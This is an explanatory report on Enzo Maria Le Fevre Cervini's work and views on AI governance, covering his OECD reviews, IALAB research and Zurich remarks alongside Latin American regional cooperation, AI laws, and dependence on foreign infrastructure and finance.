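# Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini on AI governance and regional cooperation in Latin America

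## Who is Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini, and what is his work on Latin America?

Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini is a European Commission official and a senior researcher at IALAB, the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the University of Buenos Aires law faculty. He works mainly on how governments use AI and other new technologies in their own administrations. His documented work with Latin America goes back to 2017, when he advised on a review of Brazil's digital government as an expert for the Italian government. His later work includes a 2019 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on public policy, and a co-authored book on AI and employment that grew out of a project in Buenos Aires.

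Latin American governments have mostly approached AI country by country, through national strategies, which are published plans for developing, using and regulating AI. The region's first strategies largely stated aspirations. Since the arrival of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), many governments have been revising their strategies, and several congresses have been debating AI laws. Cooperation between countries has grown more slowly. In 2022, the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, prepared with the development bank CAF, described growing collaboration among some of the region's countries and compared it with the 2018 declaration in which all European Union members committed to work together on AI.

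Two kinds of outside institution matter here, development banks and multilateral organisations. Development banks are publicly owned and provide loans and technical help for development. The main regional ones are CAF and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), and Uruguay told the OECD that it had obtained financing for AI projects through arrangements with both. Multilateral organisations, such as the OECD, UNESCO and the UN's regional commission ECLAC, have states as members and mostly supply standards, comparisons and advice. For example, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and UNESCO then issued a method for countries to assess how ready they are to apply it. Le Fevre Cervini's own dealings with Latin American governments have been through the OECD.

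### Posts and affiliations

He came to digital government from conflict resolution and the prevention of mass atrocities. A biography published by Italy's defence ministry lists a research post at Columbia University's conflict resolution centre from 2006 to 2010, and work for the Hungarian foreign ministry from 2008 to 2011 on setting up a foundation for the prevention of genocide and mass atrocities. He later directed research at the Budapest Centre for Mass Atrocities Prevention. From 2015 to 2017, before he worked with the OECD on technology, he followed its discussions on fisheries for the Italian agriculture ministry.

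From 2017 to 2020 he was a senior expert on international and European affairs at the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which answers to the prime minister's office and coordinates how Italian public bodies buy and use information technology. According to the Ministero della Difesa, he coordinated an OECD group on AI and blockchain in the public sector for the agency, and in 2018 he helped draft Italy's white paper on AI in the service of citizens.

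The technology policy consultancy RegHorizon lists his current posts on its profile page, *Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini*. At IALAB he works on the governance of emerging technologies, the digital transformation of the public sector and AI ethics. At the European Commission he is Head of Sector in the Directorate-General for Digital Services (DIGIT), the department that runs the Commission's computing. He leads initiatives there on information management, AI and information architecture. He holds a doctorate in political science from Roma Tre University and a master's degree in AI for public services from the Polytechnic University of Madrid.

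RegHorizon lists Le Fevre Cervini's two posts side by side without indicating whether he speaks about Latin America for himself or for the Commission. His duties at DIGIT, as RegHorizon describes them, concern the Commission's internal systems and include no dealings with other regions. It therefore seems safest to read what he says about Latin American policy as a researcher's own opinion unless he states otherwise. He did his earlier work for the OECD on behalf of the Italian government, and the Commission took part in that project separately, through its own departments.

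### The review of Brazil

No talk, article or interview by him specifically on AI policy in Latin America has been found. His only talk in the region with a known date was in Brasília on 4 July 2017 and was about Italy.

Le Fevre Cervini advised the OECD on its review of Brazil's digital government, though the review's recommendations are the OECD's. In a review of this kind, OECD staff examine a country's policies and write the report, and officials from other governments advise them as peers. Rygh and Vasconcelos wrote the five chapters of *Digital Government Review of Brazil* between them, one jointly. The acknowledgements thank three national peer reviewers, from Canada, Italy and Mexico, for "valuable contributions and orientation". The Italian reviewer is listed as "Enzo Maria Le Fevre", the shorter form of his name common in OECD documents.

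A 2020 biography credits him with reviewing the digital government plans of Colombia and Brazil. The acknowledgements confirm his work on Brazil. The OECD's *Digital Government Review of Colombia* covers similar topics, including the governance of digital policy, open data and the large disparities between Colombian regions, but the biography is the only evidence that he contributed to it.

In his Brasília slides, *The Italian Digital Agency*, Le Fevre (2017) offered his peers an account of Italy's three-year plan for digitalising its public administration. Under the plan, the central administration sets rules and technical standards and builds platforms that every public body can use. Central and local bodies then use those platforms to design services for their own needs. Private firms know the standards in advance, so they can plan long-term investments around them.

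Le Fevre spent much of the talk on three of these shared platforms, from a programme that Italy had only partly carried out. The first was SPID, a single digital identity for logging in to any public service. By his figures, about a million people had one by mid-2017, and it gave access to 4,273 online services. The second, a common payment system, had handled almost 1.9 million transactions. The third, a single population registry meant to replace more than 8,000 separate municipal databases, was much less advanced. In October 2016 it was still being piloted in 26 municipalities, with 6.5 million citizens.

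The slides describe an approach to coordination that combines central, common standards with freedom for the bodies that build on them. They do not mention AI or contain recommendations for Brazil. It would be a stretch to treat this approach as a proposal for Latin America, because Italy's central administration can set binding technical rules for its municipalities, while no Latin American body has comparable authority over the region's states.

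### The OECD paper on emerging technologies

The project he coordinated for AgID brought him closer to AI policy in the region. It began in a working group of the "E-Leaders", the senior digital government officials who meet under the OECD. Within that working group, Italy led a thematic group on emerging technologies, chiefly AI and blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers so that no single party can alter it unnoticed).

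The group presented a first report in Seoul on 31 October 2018. AGID's *Emerging Technologies in the PA* (2018) says the report mapped governments' first strategies, investments and best practices for promoting AI and blockchain in public administration. The report covered the European Commission and 19 countries, six of them Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay.

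Uruguay's presentation at the same meeting shows that this work was at an early stage. Clastornik (2018), in *Digital Transformation*, reported that the Uruguayan government had set up an internal AI task force to build awareness and draft a strategy for a common government framework. The government was also drawing on foreign expertise, including through knowledge exchanges with Canada and Italy. Italy therefore had working contact with at least one government in the region, but it is unclear how much of that contact went through Le Fevre Cervini or grew out of his group.

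The final version came out on 20 September 2019 as number 31 in the OECD's series of working papers on public governance. In *State of the art in the use of emerging technologies*, Ubaldi, Le Fevre and colleagues (2019) set out the main opportunities and challenges of these technologies for the public sector and gave examples of how governments were trying to adopt them. They presented their conclusions as first results, based on evidence from 20 countries. Since Seoul, Greece and Latvia had joined the list of participants and Mexico had dropped out, which left five Latin American governments. Brazil was on neither list. Of the five, only Chile was then a member of the OECD.

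Le Fevre Cervini gave his fullest account of the project in a LinkedIn article, *The state of the art in the use of emerging technologies*. He wrote that he had coordinated the work over two years, with support from colleagues in the participating governments, and that the OECD had then turned the first draft into a mature document. He believed AI and blockchain could make public administration more agile, efficient and easier to use, and therefore more trusted. He also believed governments could strengthen national research capacity and help turn technical progress into public services. But he thought the role of these technologies in the public sector was not yet mature. He valued the paper as a record of current experiments and pilots, and hoped its recommendations would help countries govern what he called the coming "technological tzunami".

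The paper's findings are not Le Fevre Cervini's personal positions. It has eight authors, the first of whom, Barbara Ubaldi, headed the OECD's work on digital government, and OECD staff reworked the text. The evidence is also probably biased, because much of it seems to have come through the government agencies that were running or planning the projects. Such agencies are better placed to report what they are trying than to judge whether it works.

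The OECD used two of the paper's findings in its 2022 assessment, with CAF, of governments in Latin America and the Caribbean (LAC). It repeated the 2019 conclusion that strong support from senior leaders, including political leaders, was the most important condition for public bodies to adopt emerging technologies. The chapter *AI use cases in LAC governments* also cited the paper as one of two sources for the point that governments most often used AI to automate simple tasks and guide decisions.

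Both findings predate generative AI. The point about leadership may well still hold, since it concerns how organisations change, but the account of typical uses is better read as a description of 2019.

### IALAB and the book on AI and work

Le Fevre Cervini's clearest tie to Buenos Aires is a book he wrote with Juan Gustavo Corvalán, who teaches administrative law at the University of Buenos Aires, and Luis Cevasco, who was a senior prosecutor in the city. The book is known in Spanish as "IA y trabajo". The English version, *Artificial Intelligence and Work*, appeared in the *Revue Internationale des Gouvernements Ouverts*, a journal on open government.

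The book came out of a joint project of IALAB and the city's public prosecutor's office. They were developing Prometea, an AI system that helps draft legal documents, and also studying the effects of AI on society. IALAB's employment research starts from statistical studies from around the world and examines how AI and robotics affect jobs and how workers will have to adapt. This research is not about strategies or cooperation between states, but Prometea is an example of a Latin American public body building an AI tool with a local university.

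It is unclear how much of the book Le Fevre Cervini wrote. Corvalán and colleagues list him third of three authors in the English version, but Corvalán and Palumbo, citing the 2019 Spanish edition, name only Cevasco and Corvalán. Since Corvalán co-wrote the book, the omission seems unlikely to be a mistake, and Le Fevre Cervini may have joined only for the English version. The book is weak evidence for any particular opinion of his, though it is good evidence that he worked with the laboratory's researchers.

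## What does he say about separate national strategies and regional cooperation?

Le Fevre Cervini has made no known statement about fragmentation or regional cooperation in Latin America. His closest argument is that European countries are too small to deal with AI separately. That reasoning partly applies to Latin America, where no country has a market as large as the United States' either. But he wants Europe to act through common policies, and Latin America has no institution that could make them for the whole region.

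He may have addressed the subject elsewhere. His January 2024 CV, published by the Italian Ministry of Defence, lists a 2022 report requested by CAF on data and AI in the justice system, a 2021 article on whether AI can improve the administration of justice, a 2020 article on Prometea, and the *Artificial Intelligence LATAM Book 2020*. Judging by their titles, the report and the two articles are about courts and public institutions, and they probably cover relations between states only briefly, if at all.

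### His argument about Europe

He made the argument on 3 October 2025 at the AI Policy Summit in Zurich, which RegHorizon co-organises. According to Digital Watch's *Policy in a Decentralised World* (2025), he spoke in a personal capacity. IALAB appears as "Yale Lab" in Digital Watch's summary of the session, so the summary is probably more reliable for the gist of his remarks than for his exact words.

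He said the United States has a large enough market to stand alone, while European countries do not. He saw fragmentation, meaning separate policies by individual states, as Europe's fundamental weakness, and he called for "Europe sovereign policies" instead. On this argument, the main harm from fragmentation is a loss of power relative to a bigger country. Other common concerns about fragmentation include the cost to companies of following many sets of rules and weaker protection for people in countries that have none. Digital Watch's summary does not attribute either concern to him.

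Another panellist, Armando Geller, who runs a Swiss simulation company, defended decentralisation as a principle, arguing that a decentralised side had already beaten a centralised opponent in 1989–91. His position is partly compatible with Le Fevre Cervini's, since Geller also wanted top-down and bottom-up policy to work together. But states that all follow one policy have fewer chances to learn from each other's experiments, a drawback that Le Fevre Cervini's reported remarks do not mention.

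Le Fevre Cervini was most specific about misinformation. He wanted regulation to prevent deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) and to make social media companies responsible for fake news. He stated only a general aim for cooperation beyond Europe. Recalling a documentary, he said that 16 heads of state had gone to Paris after the Titanic sank to agree on rules for safety at sea, and he suggested that AI needed something similar. The conference actually met in London in 1913 and 1914 and produced a treaty with specific duties, such as carrying enough lifeboats for everyone on board. His reported remarks do not cover which duties an AI treaty should contain or who should enforce them.

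### Applying the argument to Latin America

The point about market size also applies to Latin America. Brazil and Mexico, the region's largest economies, are both far smaller than the United States. Size might also matter in negotiations. The panel's moderator, Alexander Brunner, said a manager at OpenAI had told him that the company no longer made partnerships with other companies, only with countries. If suppliers negotiate with one government at a time, a group of governments that agreed on its terms in advance might get a better deal. Brunner's account is second-hand, though, and Le Fevre Cervini is not known to have proposed a joint negotiating position for Latin America.

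His remedy fits Latin America less well. The EU can pass laws that apply in all its member states, as it did with the AI Act in 2024. Latin America has no region-wide mechanism even for coordinating AI governance, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. Its governments would have to create one or rely on agreements that each country carries out voluntarily.

### How much national rules differ

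Many countries have national strategies, but their quality varies widely. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, finds that countries such as Brazil, Chile and Uruguay have robust strategies, long-term visions and bodies that coordinate different groups. Seven countries have yet to define a roadmap or consolidate a strategy. CENIA warns that this contrast could leave the region with uneven safeguards and prevent entire countries from benefiting fully from AI.

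AI laws are much rarer. Andrews (2025), in *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say*, reported that the region had hundreds of AI bills under discussion but that only Peru had passed a law. El Salvador also enacted an AI law in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, so at least two countries have one. For now, the main divide is probably between countries that have AI rules and countries that do not. Conflicts between different countries' rules are a smaller problem, though they would grow if more bills passed.

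Peru's law and a Chilean bill show what such differences could look like. Suppose a small company sells software that screens job applicants. Peru's law, passed in 2023 and updated in 2025, sorts AI systems by their risk to human rights and civil liberties and classes recruitment as high-risk. The software would therefore need human oversight, record-keeping and algorithmic transparency. Chile's bill, which the Chamber of Deputies approved in October 2025 and sent to the Senate, would also put heavier obligations on high-risk uses. But it adds measures for small and medium-sized firms and "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The company might be able to start with a supervised trial in Chile, but it would still have to meet Peru's requirements separately.

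The two approaches have a lot in common, since both treat high-risk uses more strictly. If the two countries agreed on which uses are high-risk and accepted the same records, they would avoid much of the duplicated work without needing one law for the whole region.

Some of this convergence may happen without any agreement. Jose Luis Ambrosy, an officer of the International Bar Association's Latin American forum, says the region's approach so far follows the EU model. The practitioners Andrews quoted thought EU-style regulation was unlikely to become established, despite its influence in individual countries. Both views could be right if legislators borrow the EU's risk categories but leave out much of the rest.

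Regional agreements would also leave fragmentation within countries unresolved. Technopolis Group finds that ministries, legislatures and agencies in the same country often draft strategies, bills and guidelines without coordinating, and sometimes pursue conflicting aims. A government in that position may struggle to state its own policy, let alone align it with a neighbour's.

### What cooperation has produced

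Governments have cooperated mainly through meetings and declarations. The first ministerial summit on the ethics of AI, in Santiago in 2023, produced the Santiago Declaration. At the second, in Montevideo in 2024, ministers, senior officials and experts from 20 countries discussed how to carry out AI policies and strategies. *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, published by the US think tank Brookings, describes the resulting Montevideo Declaration as focused on strengthening regional dialogue about the governance and use of AI.

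Ministerial declarations like these are political commitments. They do not by themselves change any country's law, and no court or regulator enforces them, so their effect depends on what governments then do at home. The summits did give ministers a place to meet, and 20 countries is wide participation for a region with so few AI laws.

A summit of parliamentarians in Buenos Aires on 13–14 June 2024 was smaller but closer to lawmaking. The Internet Governance Forum's *Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024) lists 30 participants from eight countries. Argentina's Chamber of Deputies organised the summit with the parliamentary branch of the Forum, a UN venue for discussing internet policy. The participants discussed how to consolidate a common regional position, create suitable regulation and promote innovation while protecting fundamental rights, and the organisers later published key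 takeaways. The participants could not commit their parliaments to anything, so the best evidence of the summit's influence would be similar provisions in the bills they later supported.

EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service of a conference in Brazil, says that by 2025 Latin American and Caribbean countries wanted more coordination among the multilateral organisations working on AI. They also wanted closer integration of the regional agendas: the EU's digital alliance with the region, the Montevideo Declaration, which EEAS attributes to UNESCO and CAF, and ECLAC's eLAC 2026 agenda. The EU was promoting itself as a partner, but the countries' concern is plausible because each agenda takes up the time of the same few officials. Another declaration would probably add little unless it connected the existing ones.

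Joint technical work depends less on political agreement. For example, institutions can build LATAM-GPT, a shared language model for the region, while their countries regulate AI differently. A national strategy can also produce something that neighbouring countries can use. Chile created CENIA under its 2021 national AI policy, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The centre now promotes regional cooperation and publishes an index that compares the region's countries.

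### Unequal capacity

A serious objection to relying on regional cooperation is that countries differ in what they can carry out, and a declaration does not give ministries money or staff. ECLAC finds strong enthusiasm for AI in the region's national policies, but says that governments have not matched it with decisive action or enough investment. It says Brazil and Costa Rica are beginning to change this. Governments seem unlikely to fund regional strategies if they do not fund their own.

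Countries also have different interests. Those with a developed strategy may not want to wait for others, and those without one may not want rules that suit their larger neighbours.

The IDB sees these differences as a reason to avoid uniform rules. Its paper *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* discusses institutional capacity and fragmented regional markets, and separates the choices of what, how and whom to regulate. Governments have to make these choices while trying to protect rights, encourage innovation and keep their sovereignty, aims that can conflict. The paper proposes that the bank help each country design rules proportionate to its situation while still building regional integration. Separating the choices could make agreement easier, since countries could, for example, agree on what to regulate and leave each government to decide how.

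Unequal capacity is also an argument for cooperation, because the countries with the least capacity have the most to gain from sharing. Participants in a programme described in Meridian's *AI Horizons* favoured pooling resources over costly and slow national projects. They also wanted countries to coordinate their institutions and standards while allowing for different levels of technological advancement. Such cooperation answers part of the objection, but only if the better-equipped countries are willing to contribute more at first than they get back.

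Le Fevre Cervini is not known to have replied to the objection. The Italian plan he presented in Brasília in 2017 could support a reply, since shared platforms can save small public bodies the cost of building their own, but he did not offer the plan as a model for Latin America.

### The Brookings proposal

A second Brookings article, *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, makes a case for cooperation that is specific to Latin America and more detailed than his remarks on Europe. It also starts from a different harm, which is that companies may exploit differences between countries' rules, for instance by operating where the rules are weakest, and that this could undermine trust. The article recommends shared data standards, cross-border governance procedures, joint oversight, and common technical standards on auditing, data quality and explainability (being able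 to account for how a system reached its result).

Le Fevre Cervini and Brookings agree that countries have more influence together. Brookings expects harmonisation to give the region a stronger collective voice in global debates about AI, which is close to his point about market size. Their approaches differ mainly in how much authority governments would have to give up. His European argument relies on common policies, whereas a few Latin American countries could adopt the same auditing standard without giving up any.

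Joint oversight would be harder because regulators would need legal authority to share information and act together, and in a country with no AI law they might have few AI-specific rules to enforce. Since the region has so few AI laws, common technical standards look like the more realistic place to start.

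## What does he say about foreign technology, data infrastructure and who should pay?

Le Fevre Cervini has made no known statement about Latin America's reliance on foreign AI technology or about who should pay to reduce it. He has written that many of the region's public bodies lack the digital systems that any AI, foreign or local, would need. A government that accepted this diagnosis would probably spend first on usable records and reliable connections, and only later on data centres and chips. That order of priorities is an inference from his diagnosis, and he may not share it.

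### His diagnosis

In *Can artificial intelligence improve the administration of justice?*, an article published on CAF's website, Le Fevre Cervini (2021) linked both the opportunities and the difficulties of AI in the region to uneven development. He thought it very difficult to apply AI widely and inclusively while organisations still work with processes and technologies from 70 years ago. He wrote that structural poverty and a lack of infrastructure exist alongside "very embryonic" digitalisation, connectivity and interoperability (the ability of separate computer systems to exchange data and use it).

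A judge who wants an AI system to find similar past rulings can run into problems that changing the supplier would not fix. If the courts keep their rulings on paper, the system has nothing to search. If each court stores them in its own incompatible format, the system may be able to search only one court's rulings. If the connection keeps failing, the judge will stop using the system.

The figure of 70 years is presumably an exaggeration, at least for technology, since it would mean equipment from about 1951. Part of the diagnosis is also out of date, because AI systems now read scanned pages and untidy files much better than they did in 2021, so governments can use some records without reorganising them first. But a rural courthouse without internet access still needs a connection, and an agency still needs permission to use another's data.

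A year later he wrote a report for CAF, *Uso estratégico de datos e inteligencia artificial en la justicia. Informe 6* (Le Fevre Cervini, 2022), on how Latin American countries had designed and introduced AI in their justice systems. Its abstract presents the goal as an "intelligent bureaucracy" that would make courts more efficient and transparent. It lists three challenges, none of which new hardware would solve: resistance to change among people who work in the system, the adaptation of case law, and the modernisation of procedures.

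His call in Zurich for "Europe sovereign policies" is the closest he is known to have come to discussing dependence on foreign technology. He made it while arguing about the size of European markets, and it is too general to count as a position on who should own Latin America's models, cloud services or chips.

### What infrastructure AI needs

A more recent study for the IDB, *Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* by Farca, Jalife and colleagues, covers a wider range of infrastructure. It examines what the region needs to develop and use AI, particularly in the public sector. The IDB (2026) summarises the study's answer as five pillars: generating data, storing it, processing it, transporting it, and providing environments for developing software. Financing, cybersecurity and data governance are among the conditions that support all five.

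Le Fevre Cervini's 2021 diagnosis fits some of these pillars better than others. Digitalisation generates data, connectivity transports it, and interoperability depends largely on data governance. Storage and processing need data centres and advanced chips, so dependence on foreign companies is hardest to avoid there. A government could therefore make much of the progress he describes without resolving the debate over technological sovereignty.

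The five pillars also depend on one another. A powerful computing centre is of little use to a ministry without usable data, and good data may go unused if the ministry has nowhere to process it. A lack of computing power may now be the bigger constraint for governments that already have good records, probably including some of the region's richer cities.

### What the 2025 index can test

CENIA and ECLAC's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), now in its third edition, is the obvious regional evidence to compare with his diagnosis. Garcia Taboada (2025), in *ILIA 2025*, reports that the index covers 19 countries and has three dimensions: enabling factors (digital infrastructure, data and human talent); research, development and adoption (including universities and start-ups); and governance.

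The index treats infrastructure and data as conditions for using AI, much as Le Fevre Cervini does. Its designers made this choice before scoring any country, so it does not confirm that he is right. Showing that weak infrastructure holds back adoption would require evidence that countries, or better still individual public bodies, adopted more AI after their infrastructure improved. National scores can also hide the problem he described, because a country may have fast networks in its capital while its provincial courts use paper files.

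The index and the IDB study are also not fully independent of each other. Two of the study's authors, Alberto Farca and Salma Jalife, helped prepare the index. Any agreement between the two publications about what the region lacks is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

Latin America and the Caribbean produce about 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment, according to IDB Invest, the part of the IDB group that finances private companies. Some of this gap exists because AI investment is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States. This concentration leaves many other regions short as well.

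The same figures are a poor measure of dependence. If a foreign company built a large data centre in Chile, investment in the region would rise, and so might the region's reliance on that company. Governments may therefore judge the same project differently, depending on whether they want more investment or more control.

### A data centre on national soil

Such projects are likely to become more common. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* cites projections that global demand for data centres will grow by 19% to 22% a year through 2030, which would double it within about four years. IDB Invest sees energy as one of the region's strongest attractions, and points to surplus power from the Itaipú dam in Paraguay and to Chile's strong sunlight. Unlike power from the dam, solar power needs storage or another source after dark to keep a data centre running day and night.

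Imagine that a health ministry moves its patient records into a new data centre near the capital. It also starts using an AI system there to decide which patients to call in first. A US company owns the building and runs the cloud service. The servers contain Nvidia chips, and the ministry pays another US company for the AI model. The data never leaves the country, but the ministry still depends on foreign companies in several ways:

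- **The owner.** The cloud company sets the price when the contract comes up for renewal, and it could suspend the service in a dispute. National courts have authority over the building, but US authorities may have a claim on the data too. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, they can require companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data those companies control, even if it is stored abroad.
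- **The chips.** The centre will need replacements and upgrades. If the US government restricted exports to the country, the existing chips would keep working, but the ministry might be unable to expand the system.
- **The software.** If the ministry's staff build the system around one company's tools, they will have to rewrite much of it to move elsewhere. The model's owner can also withdraw a version that the ministry has tested and approved, and the ministry would then have to test another.

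Buying the building would give the government control over access and the terms of service, but it would still need foreign chips. Some cheaper measures would help more with the software. The ministry could keep copies of its records in open formats, get a contractual right to leave, and use a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public. Holding its own encryption keys would protect stored records, but the AI system usually has to process those records in readable form.

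Switching to Chinese technology would not remove the problem. An article in Americas Quarterly, a magazine about the region's politics and business, warns that Latin America may not own the data it produces with the Chinese model DeepSeek if Chinese firms control the underlying systems. That risk is greatest when a government uses DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek also publishes model weights, so a ministry can run the model on its own servers and keep the data there. The article also warns that a model trained mainly on Chinese data may represent Latin American culture and values badly, and running the model locally would not remove that risk.

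### What banks and multilateral organisations do

Le Fevre Cervini is not known to have assigned particular tasks to these institutions. One thing they do is request and publish research, as CAF did with his 2022 report, which it published for other governments to use. Such research costs little compared with infrastructure, and it can help a government avoid another country's mistakes if it covers failed projects as well as successful ones.

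In their joint work, CAF and UNESCO have mostly brought governments together, as with the Montevideo Declaration. In a regional position paper released by Globethics (2026), a network concerned with ethics in education, a group of organisations asks states and international organisations to adopt UNESCO's readiness assessment as a common diagnostic tool. The group also wants international cooperation to support regional computing infrastructure, independent capacity to audit AI, and the training and retention of skilled people.

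These organisations go further than Le Fevre Cervini by making technological sovereignty an explicit aim. They share his concern with basics and ask for dedicated financing for connectivity, digital literacy and the changes AI brings to work. Their proposal on auditing could be especially useful to a small country, because its officials could learn to test a foreign system long before the country could build a replacement.

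The IDB is more cautious about sovereignty, and *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* weighs it against other aims. For example, a rule that all public data must stay in the country might strengthen a government's control but leave local start-ups with fewer and more expensive cloud services. The bank does not propose uniform rules, so each government would have to decide how much to give up for sovereignty.

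The EU's digital alliance with the region has also done much of its AI work through meetings. EEAS describes a policy dialogue in São Paulo from 1 to 3 July 2025, the third in a series on AI and online platforms. The EU and the Brazilian government organised it with ECLAC, the German development agency GIZ, a UNESCO-backed AI research centre and the body that runs Brazil's internet domain names. Before that year's summit between the EU and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), Fundación Carolina (2025), a Spanish foundation, argued that the alliance should be a top priority and should concentrate on connectivity infrastructure, cybersecurity, AI and green technologies. Connectivity is the area closest to Le Fevre Cervini's diagnosis, but his job at the Commission is no reason to attribute the alliance's programme to him.

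### Would buying be better than building?

Poorer states would often find it cheaper to rent computing power than to own it. A data centre costs a great deal before anyone uses it, and its chips lose value quickly. If a government used its own computing cluster only a tenth of the time, the purchase cost per hour of use would be ten times as high as at full use. A cloud company avoids much of this waste by sharing its machines among many customers. Several governments could do the same with a regional centre, though they would have to agree on where to put it and who gets to use it first.

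Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* cites Switzerland's language model as proof that countries can build sovereign AI. But it finds that Latin America's prospects depend on the political will to invest for the long term and on institutions able to sustain the work. Even a well-funded national model could soon be out of date if the government cannot keep its engineers after an election.

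Le Fevre Cervini has no known reply to this objection, but his diagnosis is compatible with it. Better records and connections are useful whether a government rents its AI or builds it. They also strengthen its bargaining position, because a ministry with well-organised data can change suppliers more easily. Some inputs have to come from the region either way. The team behind LATAM-GPT, for instance, is using court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia, which a foreign supplier could not produce.

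### Whose priorities come with the money?

Outside lenders and partners may favour projects that serve their own interests. A second article in Americas Quarterly compares the AI plans of the United States and China. It calls the American plan a "digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, because the plan uses export controls and dependence on infrastructure to exclude rivals. China's plan promises shared infrastructure and knowledge, but the article warns that countries adopting the Chinese model wholesale could replace one dependence with another.

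This criticism applies less to the regional banks, though the degree varies. CAF belongs mostly to Latin American and Caribbean states, while the United States holds about 30% of the votes at the IDB. Commercial priorities may matter as much as political ones. IDB Invest looks for projects with real demand and measurable results, which is a sensible test for a lender to private companies. A data centre with paying customers can easily pass that test, but a programme to digitise provincial court files earns no revenue. If the region relied mainly on private finance, it could end up with impressive computing facilities and the same outdated processes that Le Fevre Cervini described in 2021. Governments would probably have to pay for less profitable work, such as digitising court files, from their own budgets or with public loans.
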